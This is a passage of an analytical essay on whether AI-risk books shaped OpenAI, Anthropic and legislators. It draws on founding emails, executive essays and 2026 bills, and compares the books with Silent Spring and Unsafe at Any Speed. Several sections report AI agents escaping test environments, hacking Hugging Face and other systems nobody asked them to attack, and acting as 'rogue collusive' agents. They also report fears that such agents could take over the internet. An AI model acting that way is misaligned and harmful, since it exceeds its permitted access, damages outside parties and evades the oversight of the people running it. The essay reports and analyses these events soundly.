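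The book could affect work decisions at an AI company, a chip maker or a regulator. But an AI company employee who is fully persuaded may conclude that they should leave. If the most persuaded people resign, a survey of those who remain will show little effect from the book, or even a drop in concern. Researchers would also have to follow the people who left.

### Records that would show an effect

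The most convincing evidence would come from a company that randomly assigned half of its teams to read *If Anyone Builds It* in the spring and the rest to read it in the autumn. Over the summer, the company could compare how many product launches each group delayed for safety testing, how many staff hours went to safety work, how often people raised concerns and how many resigned. All the teams would have the same chief executive and see the same news, so neither could explain a difference between the groups. Teams talk to one another, which would make the comparison less clear, but probably not enough to hide a large effect.

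Without an experiment, dated documents would help show a book's influence. A memo would be decent evidence if it proposed a new safety rule, cited an argument from the book and was written soon after the memo's author first read it. The evidence would be stronger if an earlier draft by the same person lacked the rule. A chief executive's recollection, years later, that everyone at the company was reading Bostrom would be much weaker evidence.

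Comparing an institution's decisions before and after it assigns a book is a risky way to judge the book's influence. In February 2026, a few months after Rhodes's visit, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic blamed competitive pressure and a lack of regulation. Nobody would seriously suggest that the book club weakened the policy, but if Anthropic had tightened it that month, someone would probably have credited Rhodes on the same evidence.

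## Did these books shape the AI companies?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably played a part in the founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI would probably have existed without it. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both praised the book publicly before they started planning the company. There is no comparable evidence that *If Anyone Builds It* has influenced an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development a year after the book came out, but he said that recent events had convinced him.

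### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI

Musk later sued Altman, and the case made many of the founders' emails public, so we can compare what they wrote in 2015 with what they said afterward. In the table, "time only" means that only the order of the dates connects an event to the book.

| Date | Event | Link to the book |
|---|---|---|
| July 3, 2014 | Oxford publishes *Superintelligence* in Britain | |
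| August 3, 2014 | Musk recommends it on Twitter | Names the book |
| January 2015 | Musk gives $10 million for AI safety research | Time only |
| By March 6, 2015 | Altman recommends it on his blog | Names the book |
| May 25, 2015 | Altman suggests an AI project to Musk | Time only |
| June 24, 2015 | Altman sends a plan, and Musk agrees | Time only |
| December 11, 2015 | OpenAI launches | Time only |
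| January 2, 2016 | The founders discuss a critique that draws on Bostrom | Responds to his argument |

Musk recommended Bostrom's book a month before the American edition came out. His $10 million gift went to the Future of Life Institute, which passed it on to researchers. This was a large sum for the field. GiveWell noted that year that MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million. The gift is consistent with the fear Musk had voiced on Twitter, but he may have had that fear before he read the book.

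Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Like Bostrom, he thought such a machine could wipe people out without malice, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. He called Bostrom's book excellent and the best thing he had seen on the topic. The date comes from Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), which covered his views on March 6.

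This is the strongest evidence that the books influenced the companies, but Altman didn't write that the book had changed his mind. He traced some of his other ideas to his time as a student. He had learned in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in unexpected ways, and his adviser had suggested that all human intelligence might come from a single algorithm.

In the follow-up post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman hoped that people could quickly agree on a strategy for regulation. By May he was thinking about building the technology himself. He wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same message, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", but he didn't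 mention Bostrom.

The plan Altman sent in June doesn't mention Bostrom either, but three of the five people he proposed to govern the project had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* within the previous eleven months. The five were Altman himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman and Musk had also been discussing an open letter on regulation, which Altman now suggested holding back until the project was under way.

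Even if OpenAI's founders got their fear of AI from Bostrom, they didn't adopt his remedy. Goertzel (2015), in a long critical review also titled *Superintelligence*, reads Bostrom as favoring heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps restricting the work to a small group of government-approved researchers. OpenAI's founders announced that they would spread the technology as widely as possible.

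### What else could explain OpenAI?

Fear of Google has the best support in the emails. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, and in February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". An email in The Tech Emails Files, a collection of exhibits from the lawsuit, says that Musk and OpenAI's other leaders feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. When a journalist asked Musk in April 2016 to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called such fears hysterical, Musk answered that he and the others had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI.

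Rivalry with Google isn't a completely separate explanation, though. A company that loses a race to Google normally loses only money, but Musk thought the whole world would lose. That makes sense only if the first very capable AI could give its owner enormous power. Bostrom's warning of a takeover could have been one reason Google's lead looked so frightening.

Unlike Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's earlier writing has a founder's own statement that it mattered to the decision to start OpenAI. In a February 2023 tweet, reproduced in part by the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and had "got many of us interested" in it. Ball quotes Altman as also calling Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

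I would give Altman's remark crediting Yudkowsky with a role in OpenAI's founding less weight than it seems to deserve. Altman wrote it more than seven years after the founding, when Yudkowsky was publicly warning that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed, so Altman may have been teasing his harshest critic. Yudkowsky had also written two months earlier that he couldn't remember meeting Altman, so any influence probably came through his essays or through people they both knew.

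Altman could easily have heard the argument from friends if Bostrom had never written a book. He thanked seven readers for comments on drafts of his two posts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, and "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei had taken part in a long debate with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in October 2013, eight months before *Superintelligence* appeared. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to the 62-page record.

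Progress in deep learning explains why anyone thought an AI company could succeed. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman was already saying in 2014 that he wanted to start an AGI effort, and that some people were afraid to talk to him because of it. He pursued Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, the program that showed how well neural networks could recognize images. If Altman had this ambition in the first half of 2014, he had it before the book came out.

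Without *Superintelligence*, Google would still have owned DeepMind, neural networks would still have been improving, and Yudkowsky's essays would still have been online. The book probably made AGI a more respectable subject. Talking about AGI could make a person look odd in 2014, but this book was written by an Oxford philosopher and published by a university press, and Musk, Gates and Altman could all recommend it. That may have made it easier to recruit people and raise money, but nothing in the emails shows that it did.

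### Did the warnings speed up AI?

If warnings about superintelligence helped to create OpenAI, they may have helped to start the race they were meant to prevent. Someone could read that AI might become the most powerful technology ever, conclude that nobody can stop it, and decide that a careful person had better build it first. Altman took the last two of these steps in an email in May 2015.

The pattern is older than the popular books. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. But Yudkowsky originally wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, so some of the interest he created came from his enthusiasm rather than his warnings.

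Musk's money is the most concrete evidence. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to make AI safer. In November he told his co-founders to announce a commitment of $1 billion for OpenAI, because $100 million would look hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't, which could have been up to a hundred times his safety gift. Three months later Altman asked him for less, $20 million a year for three years. Some of OpenAI's money paid for safety research, but Musk's fear of AI still seems to have led him to spend more on building it than on studying the danger.

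Skeptics can point out that the AI race had already begun. In a February 2016 email, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year. Companies were paying that much because neural networks worked. Swoboda and colleagues attribute later investment to ChatGPT's success, but OpenAI made ChatGPT, so this doesn't show whether the books played a part.

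Another reply is that the warnings improved the race even if they sped it up. On this view, someone was going to build advanced AI, and it is better for founders who worry about it to lead than for a hedge fund or an indifferent software company to get there first. This is plausible, but a founder's worries don't decide what a company does. In Alexander's account, Amodei led a pro-safety faction at OpenAI against a pro-business faction under Brockman, and Brockman usually won.

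The warnings probably brought some talent and money into AI sooner than they would have come otherwise. Nobody knows whether that advanced the technology by months or by years, because there is no way to observe how AI would have developed from 2015 onward without them.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have learned from this. A reader of *Superintelligence* could conclude that the right people should build superintelligent AI, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rules that out with the word "anyone" in its title.

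### Can anyone trace a company policy to a book?

OpenAI's policy on openness is the best candidate for such influence. Six days after the company launched, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued that publishing everything would be dangerous if Bostrom was right about a "hard takeoff" (a fast takeoff), because well-meaning people would have no time to catch up with whoever moved first. The post referred readers to *Superintelligence* for the details.

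Someone emailed the post to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders on January 2, 2016. Sutskever replied within the hour. He agreed that in a hard takeoff, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that openness was good for recruitment for the time being, and Musk answered his email with "Yup".

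An argument from Bostrom's book reached the founders, and OpenAI later became more secretive. But the founders were already planning to hold back dangerous technology. In November 2015, before the company existed, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release anything that might compromise humanity's safety. OpenAI also gained strong commercial reasons for secrecy. One can say at most that Bostrom's argument gave the founders a reason to do what they were already inclined to do.

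No company's safety framework, which sets out the precautions a lab will take as its models become more capable, is publicly known to have come from a book. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's Amodei describes other influences. He writes that progress in AI drew him into the field in 2014, because he thought it could speed up medical research, and that he was working on its risks by 2016. He credits a magazine essay by Bill Joy, which he read about 25 years ago, with a "profound impact" on him, though he still considers it too pessimistic.

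Amodei's ideas about cooperation between companies are nearly as old as OpenAI. Alexander quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei said he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate as their number grew. That year Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who told OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might avert a catastrophic arms race and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

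In 2023, Altman, the head of OpenAI, sent a draft of the company's statement about its plans for AGI to Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It*. Soares wrote comments and later published them as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. He found that Altman had deleted or rephrased some sentences to allow for more points of view, sometimes including Soares's, but hadn't engaged with the main disagreements. If Soares's arguments had so little effect when Altman had asked for them, it would be surprising if the same arguments had much more effect in a book.

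### How companies responded to *If Anyone Builds It*

None of the leading AI companies seems to have published a reply to the book. The closest thing to a corporate rebuttal came from the founders of Mechanize, a much smaller company than those Yudkowsky and Soares most want to stop.

Amodei answered the book's argument in January 2026, four months after the book came out, but didn't name it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he warns against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the danger. He complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, so he was describing a debate that began before the book.

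He accepts more of the case than this language suggests. He agrees that training an AI is closer to growing something than building it, and that much can go wrong. But he rejects the claim that training on many tasks will inevitably teach an AI to seek power because power helps with all of them. He thinks this claim mistakes "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and don't single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He still expects some models to behave destructively for strange reasons. For example, one might decide that it is in a video game and that it wins by defeating everyone else.

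He was blunter about the remedy, calling the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped or slowed down, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that authoritarian governments would carry on even if every democracy did the same.

By September he had changed his mind about slowing down. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), from June, already said that the modest measures Anthropic had been supporting, such as transparency laws, were not enough. Then, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

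1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that both of his rivals supported him.

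The essay came out within days of the book's first anniversary, but Amodei gave two reasons other than the book. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He also wrote that he had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

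The order of events supports his account. Four months after the book appeared, he still called a substantial slowdown untenable, and he changed his position after the incidents. The book might have made him take the incidents more seriously, but he hasn't said so. He also still opposes the book's main demand. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably welcome the limits but say they don't go nearly far enough.

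### Is talk of extinction marketing?

Many critics think these warnings help the companies. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) argues that stories about all-powerful AI have left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He points out that the field has always used its name to raise money. The computer scientist John McCarthy admitted that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" while seeking funding for a 1956 summer study, after a less exciting proposal had failed.

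Such critics could cite Altman's September interview with Axios (2026). He said that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that they would be "sobering for everybody". OpenAI was about to release one of them, so it is hard to separate the warning from the advertising.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes other possible benefits. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look like cautious market leaders. They also had a chance to write the rules for their own industry. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as the military AI systems that already help kill people.

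Alexander replies that the warnings are sincere. The heads of these companies were giving them before they had anything to sell, Altman in a 2015 post and Amodei in a 2013 debate with Yudkowsky. People with no stake in the companies are also worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Some people have also risked a fortune to speak out, such as Kokotajlo, who put $2 million in shares at risk when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticize it.

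This rules out the idea that executives invented the danger to sell chatbots. But a sincere belief can also be profitable, and Merchant mainly asks who benefits from the story. The founding emails show that concern about safety helped OpenAI in at least one way, by attracting talent, which is what AI companies compete for most fiercely. On the day of the launch, DeepMind was trying to lure away OpenAI's new recruits with higher pay, and Altman assured Musk that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Amodei similarly says that many people have taken jobs at Anthropic because of some responsible practice.

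No current employee of a leading AI company endorsed *If Anyone Builds It*, and Amodei attacked the kind of thinking he associates with its conclusion. This suggests that the companies don't see all talk of extinction as good marketing. If they did, they should have welcomed a bestseller that says their products will be powerful enough to kill everyone.

This test does not rule out a subtler version of the charge, that the companies want people to believe AI is extremely dangerous but that Anthropic or OpenAI can be trusted to handle it. Companies with that aim would talk about the danger, reject a ban and offer to help write the rules, and they have done all of this. But executives who sincerely thought the risk was serious but manageable would do the same things, so these actions don't show which explanation is correct.

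The sacrifices that companies make and the rules they support are better evidence of their motives than their statements are. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A long pause would be very expensive just before a stock-market listing, but a pause of a few days would cost little and bring publicity. Two state AI safety laws that Amodei has praised exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so supporting them would be a poor way for Anthropic to crush smaller rivals. Anthropic could still want rules that it can easily meet itself. It would be much harder to accuse a company of marketing if it supported a limit that stopped its own next model, and kept supporting that limit while a competitor caught up.

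## Have these books changed what governments do?

There is no public evidence that any government has changed a law, a budget or a rule because of *If Anyone Builds It*. The clearest link between the book and a legislature is a US House bill that Brad Sherman, a Democrat from Los Angeles, developed in consultation with Soares. Sherman had been warning about superintelligent computers since 2005. Far more politicians took up the subject in the summer and autumn of 2026, but they said they were responding to AI agents that had broken out of test environments and to warnings from inside the AI companies.

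### Brad Sherman's bill

Yudkowsky and Soares report that Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026. He recommended it, complained that the AI companies weren't focused on the problem it raises, and said more or less that the title tells it all. This is an endorsement on the five levels of influence.

*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a page from Rep. Brad Sherman's office, confirms that Sherman takes the book seriously. It says that the book's title summarizes the risk, and it names Soares as a consultant on the bill. The bill would fund research grants and set up a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Researchers there would look for ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman suggests spending "a few million" dollars.

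This is far from what the book asks for. The same page says that Musk and others called for a six-month pause in 2023, but that the pause didn't happen, "nor is any future pause likely". The legislator who has worked most openly with one of the book's authors therefore starts from the view that their remedy is unlikely to be adopted.

He also describes the danger somewhat differently from the book. In a June 2026 graduation speech at the University of California, Los Angeles, published by his office as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), he told students that, according to the book, a self-aware AI would find humanity annoying and threatening. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly expect AI to be indifferent to humanity, and their argument doesn't need it to be self-aware.

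Sherman's version is his own and older than the book. In 2005 he told UCLA's graduates that engineers were about thirty years away from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. In 2008 he held hearings on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could be a model for controlling such technologies. He also has a worry that did not come from Yudkowsky, that genetic engineers will create "a thousand-pound mammal with a ninety-pound brain".

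The book therefore can't have started Sherman's concern, but it may have given him an adviser, a prop and some hope that his colleagues would finally listen. Within months of its release, he introduced the bill, which he called the most important legislation he would ever introduce. But by then chatbots had also made the subject much easier to raise than it was in 2005. A draft of the bill from before he consulted Soares would show what Soares added, but no such draft is public.

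Sherman (2026) also tried a smaller step in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposing that Congress declare its support for government research with AI companies on how to stop AI systems from setting their own goals. Such a declaration, called a "sense of Congress", is not legally binding and provides no funding.

### What members of Congress told MIRI

In December 2025 MIRI wrote that "various U.S. Members of Congress" had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI didn't say who or how many they were, or give an example of what anyone had changed their mind about, and nobody outside MIRI has confirmed this second-hand account. Even Sherman credits the book with summing up the risk, not with persuading him of it.

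Legislators who meet an author usually praise the book, so the remark carries less weight. MIRI didn't oversell it, and added that it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action". Politicians who were persuaded might also have good reasons not to say so. In September 2026, a senior House Democrat said anonymously in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. If many members agree, one who was privately convinced by a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might prefer to talk about something milder. The Democrat's comment also counts against Soares's view that bluntness works better with politicians than caution.

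### The testimony in Ottawa

On November 26, 2025, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified before a Canadian committee that was studying AI (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, 2025). In his five-minute opening statement, Bourgon made the book's argument without mentioning the book. He told members of Parliament that Canada could start a global conversation, and that the House could ask the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath.

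The MPs' response was mixed. One MP, Hardy, called Bourgon a "doomer" and recalled that scientists had once said a person traveling at 100 kilometers an hour would die. Bourgon answered that many past warnings about technology were wrong but that the one about nuclear weapons was right. The other witness, a privacy lawyer named Antoine Guilmain, said he couldn't define superintelligence and questioned a moratorium on something nobody could define. Much of the session was about ordinary regulation, such as what the European Union's AI law would cost a small gym that wanted to use AI to track its members' movements.

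The study didn't come from the book. Luc Thériault, the MP who proposed it, said a statement by leading scientists had blown him away. He called it the "Statement on Superintelligence", the name of an open letter from October 2025, but the words he cited, about pandemics and nuclear war, are from the one-sentence statement of 2023. This is a small example of how people can misreport what influenced them, even when they have no reason to mislead anyone.

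The committee adopted the motion for the study on September 17, 2025, one day after *If Anyone Builds It* went on sale in the United States. Someone who knew only these dates might take the motion for an early success of the book.

MIRI did reach Thériault, but through its paper on building an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to stop AI development if governments decide to. MIRI had also been getting invitations from legislators before it had a book to promote. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) thanked four US senators for inviting him to a forum on "doomsday scenarios", almost two years before the book came out. Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, was also a witness at a later meeting of the committee's study, but as a representative of the Future of Life Institute.

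### The draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares published their draft treaty on the book's website when it was released, and MIRI's governance team then developed it into a longer international agreement. MIRI's staff don't seem to expect any state to sign it as written. In June 2026, the newsletter *Announcing* (MIRI, 2026) described a sample treaty meant to show that a global halt is possible.

This is a sensible purpose, since the most common objection to the book was that its remedy couldn't happen, but it is also a modest one. No government has publicly proposed the treaty or anything that uses its limits on chips and training runs. MIRI says that people in governments and think tanks have called its governance papers useful, and one of its researchers was invited to speak about verification to the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. A treaty needs this kind of attention from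 specialists early on, but negotiations are still several steps away.

### Boris Johnson at the United Nations

Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, was the most prominent leader to quote one of the other authors. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2021, he compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old who roughly knows how to drive and how to unlock the drinks cabinet. He credited Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, with the remark that we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble.

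Boris Johnson quoted Toby Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly about climate change. He was preparing to host a climate summit in Glasgow, and he used Ord's line to tell other countries to grow up and cut their emissions. He did not adopt Ord's view that AI is a much larger existential risk than climate change. Johnson had already asked the same assembly in 2019, before Ord's *The Precipice* came out, whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", so the book was not what alerted him to AI.

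| Item | Level | Who reports it | Confirmed outside MIRI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman holds up the book | Endorsement | Yudkowsky and Soares | Partly: his office cites the book elsewhere |
| Sherman's bill | Stated influence at most | Sherman's office | Yes |
| Members of Congress credit the book | Stated influence | MIRI | No |
| Bourgon testifies in Ottawa | Attention, to MIRI more than to the book | The committee | Yes |
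| Draft treaty | Attention | MIRI | Publication yes, official interest no |
| Johnson quotes Ord | Endorsement, on another subject | British government | Yes |

Nothing in the table amounts to a change in what governments do. Sherman's bill would be the best candidate if Congress passed it, but someone would still have to show that he wouldn't have written it anyway.

### What else happened in 2026

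Congress became much more interested in AI catastrophe during 2026, and there are at least four explanations that don't involve a book.

In late July OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to an article on the site of Lieu's office, it would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful AI systems. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, with fines of up to $20 million a day. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office, announces the next bill, a plan to monitor how good AI systems are becoming at AI research. It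 also cites an escape, saying that an AI system had broken out of an internal evaluation the month before.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Solender reported that within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) called the resignation the "latest catalyst".

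Campaign groups had also been lobbying legislators directly. ControlAI, which wants an international ban on superintelligence, has testified before four committees of the Canadian Parliament, including the one that heard Bourgon. Canadian MPs have signed the group's *Campaign Statement*, which asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligent AI. That is closer to the remedy in *If Anyone Builds It* than anything Sherman has proposed. In Washington, other groups supported the kill switch bill, and Lieu's office published their praise.

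The last of the four is the November election, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027. Many of them had already told Solender that AI would have to wait for the new Congress, since Republican leaders showed no urgency and the House had only four more days in session before the vote. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the election will have been one of the conditions for it, and the Democrats' win can't be credited to Yudkowsky and Soares.

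Politicians who explained their own alarm mostly mentioned the first two of these. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Schiff (2026) pointed to AI experts, industry executives and "rogue collusive AI agents". He also wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years. Bernie Sanders argued that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, letting them go on is irresponsible.

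### Why the dates can't settle it

All of this happened within fourteen months of the book's release, so any law that results will come after the book, the breakouts, Coxon's post, the lobbying and the election. An outsider can't tell from that sequence whether the book had any effect, because the same bills could have appeared on the same days either way. Legislators may have reacted to a hacking incident as they would have without the book. Or a few aides may have read it over the winter, understood in July what an AI escaping from its test could mean, and pushed their bosses to act.

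The date of a bill is also a poor guide to when its sponsors had the idea. Lieu and Moran introduced theirs within days of OpenAI's disclosure, which is very fast for legislation, so they may well have been working on it already. Moran had certainly been thinking about the subject by June 25, 2025, almost three months before *If Anyone Builds It* came out. He attended that day's hearing, recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), and Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes him as saying that AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development. The hacking incident probably explains the bill's timing better than it explains why Moran wanted one.

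The best period for judging the book's own effect is from its release to the end of March 2026, before Anthropic held back Mythos and before the agents got loose. During those six months the book had unusually wide publicity and less competition from events. The known results are some private compliments and someone holding up a copy in Congress. In April, a House subcommittee's discussion of AI turned to fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, but by then Mythos was in the news. The more ambitious bills came after that. This timing suggests that events mattered more than the book, but it isn't conclusive, because Congress is slow and a book may take longer than six months to have an effect.

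The rival causes are also partly connected to the book's authors, through MIRI. Hubinger, who backed Coxon, was a researcher there before he joined Anthropic. If his warning influenced anyone in Congress, MIRI should get a little of the credit, but the book probably had no part in it.

Events also gave the authors opportunities to be heard. The news site Zeteo published Soares's essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), which its editor introduced by referring to the past week's warnings from researchers and executives. Those warnings gave the editor a reason to ask for an essay, and Soares was a natural choice because of his book. Something similar may happen in politicians' offices. *Today might be my last birthday*, a post by an advocate who has tried to get governments to listen, lists the book's endorsements among several things that make this easier, along with the scientists'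 statement of 2023 and Hinton's Nobel Prize. On this account, the book helps advocates get meetings, but more through its endorsers than through its argument.

A bill's wording is better evidence of a book's influence than its timing, because legislators who borrow a proposal often keep its details. A useful test is the boldest bill of 2026, which Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced on September 23. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of AI had written safety rules, and require that department to pursue international agreements on a ban. It would also forbid systems with warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design biological weapons.

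The Sanders and Casar bill shares the book's general aim but not its method, at least in that description. The draft treaty counts chips and computing operations because its drafters don't trust anyone to recognize a dangerous system in time, while the bill relies on recognizing what a system can do. If the bill had capped training runs at 10²⁴ operations, its origin would be easy to guess. Without such a detail, the resemblance could come from the book, from ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute, or from the fairly obvious idea that something that might kill everyone should be illegal.

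A book's vocabulary can also spread without its argument. Donald Trump told the United Nations that week that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did much to make the word familiar. Trump used it to praise the race that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

### Three earlier warnings

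Some other books that warned of disaster were followed by laws. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) attacked the careless use of pesticides, and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous cars. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at MIT, used a computer model to argue that growth in population and industry would end in collapse within about a century. It sold millions of copies, but no major government adopted its program.

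| Book | Hearing | What government did |
|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, September 1962 | Carson testifies, June 1963 | Pesticide law tightened, 1964; most uses of DDT ended, 1972 |
| *Unsafe at Any Speed*, November 1965 | Nader testifies, February 1966 | Federal car safety law, September 1966 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, March 1972 | House hearing on growth, 1973 | Official study, 1977–1980; no law to limit growth |
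| *If Anyone Builds It*, September 2025 | Sherman holds it up, January 2026 | No law by early December 2026 |

Carson's influence is the best documented, because the president and his science advisers acknowledged it on record. *The New Yorker* began printing excerpts from *Silent Spring* in June 1962. When a reporter asked President Kennedy about pesticides that August, he said that federal agencies were looking into them, particularly since Miss Carson's book. His science advisers wrote in a May 1963 report that people had been generally unaware of the danger until *Silent Spring*. A year later, Congress closed a loophole that had let companies go on selling a pesticide after the Agriculture Department refused to register it.

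Events also helped Carson. In July 1962 Americans learned how narrowly they had escaped thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and Carson compared it to pesticides. American DDT use had already peaked in 1959, partly because insects were becoming resistant. The government ended most uses of DDT ten years after her book. By then a new environmental movement had sued repeatedly, and the country had an Environmental Protection Agency to make the decision.

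Nader succeeded more quickly, but the Senate was already examining car safety before his book came out. Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee opened its hearings in March 1965, eight months before publication, and Nader was advising its staff. General Motors then hired detectives to look into Nader's private life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologize to the subcommittee in front of television cameras. The safety bill passed both houses without a vote against it. The book supplied the evidence, but the vote probably would not have been unanimous if General Motors had not hired the detectives.

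*The Limits to Growth* shows that a book can persuade someone powerful and still change little. Sicco Mansholt, a Dutch politician, read the study before its release and wrote in February 1972 that Europe should stop pursuing economic growth for its own sake. The next month he became president of the European Commission. He served for less than a year, and Europe went on pursuing growth. The 1973 oil crisis then made scarcity vivid to the public, but governments responded by looking for more oil and using it more efficiently. In 1977 President Carter ordered an official study of the same questions. It came out in 1980 with similar warnings, and the next administration ignored it.

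Carson and Nader had several advantages over *The Limits to Growth*, and *If Anyone Builds It* shares only some of them.

*Unsafe at Any Speed* and *Silent Spring* described harm that was already happening. Nearly 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and people could find dead birds on their lawns. *The Limits to Growth*, by Meadows and her colleagues, relied on projections. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also made a prediction. The breakouts of 2026 have since provided a real example, but a hacked company is much less persuasive than the death of a relative.

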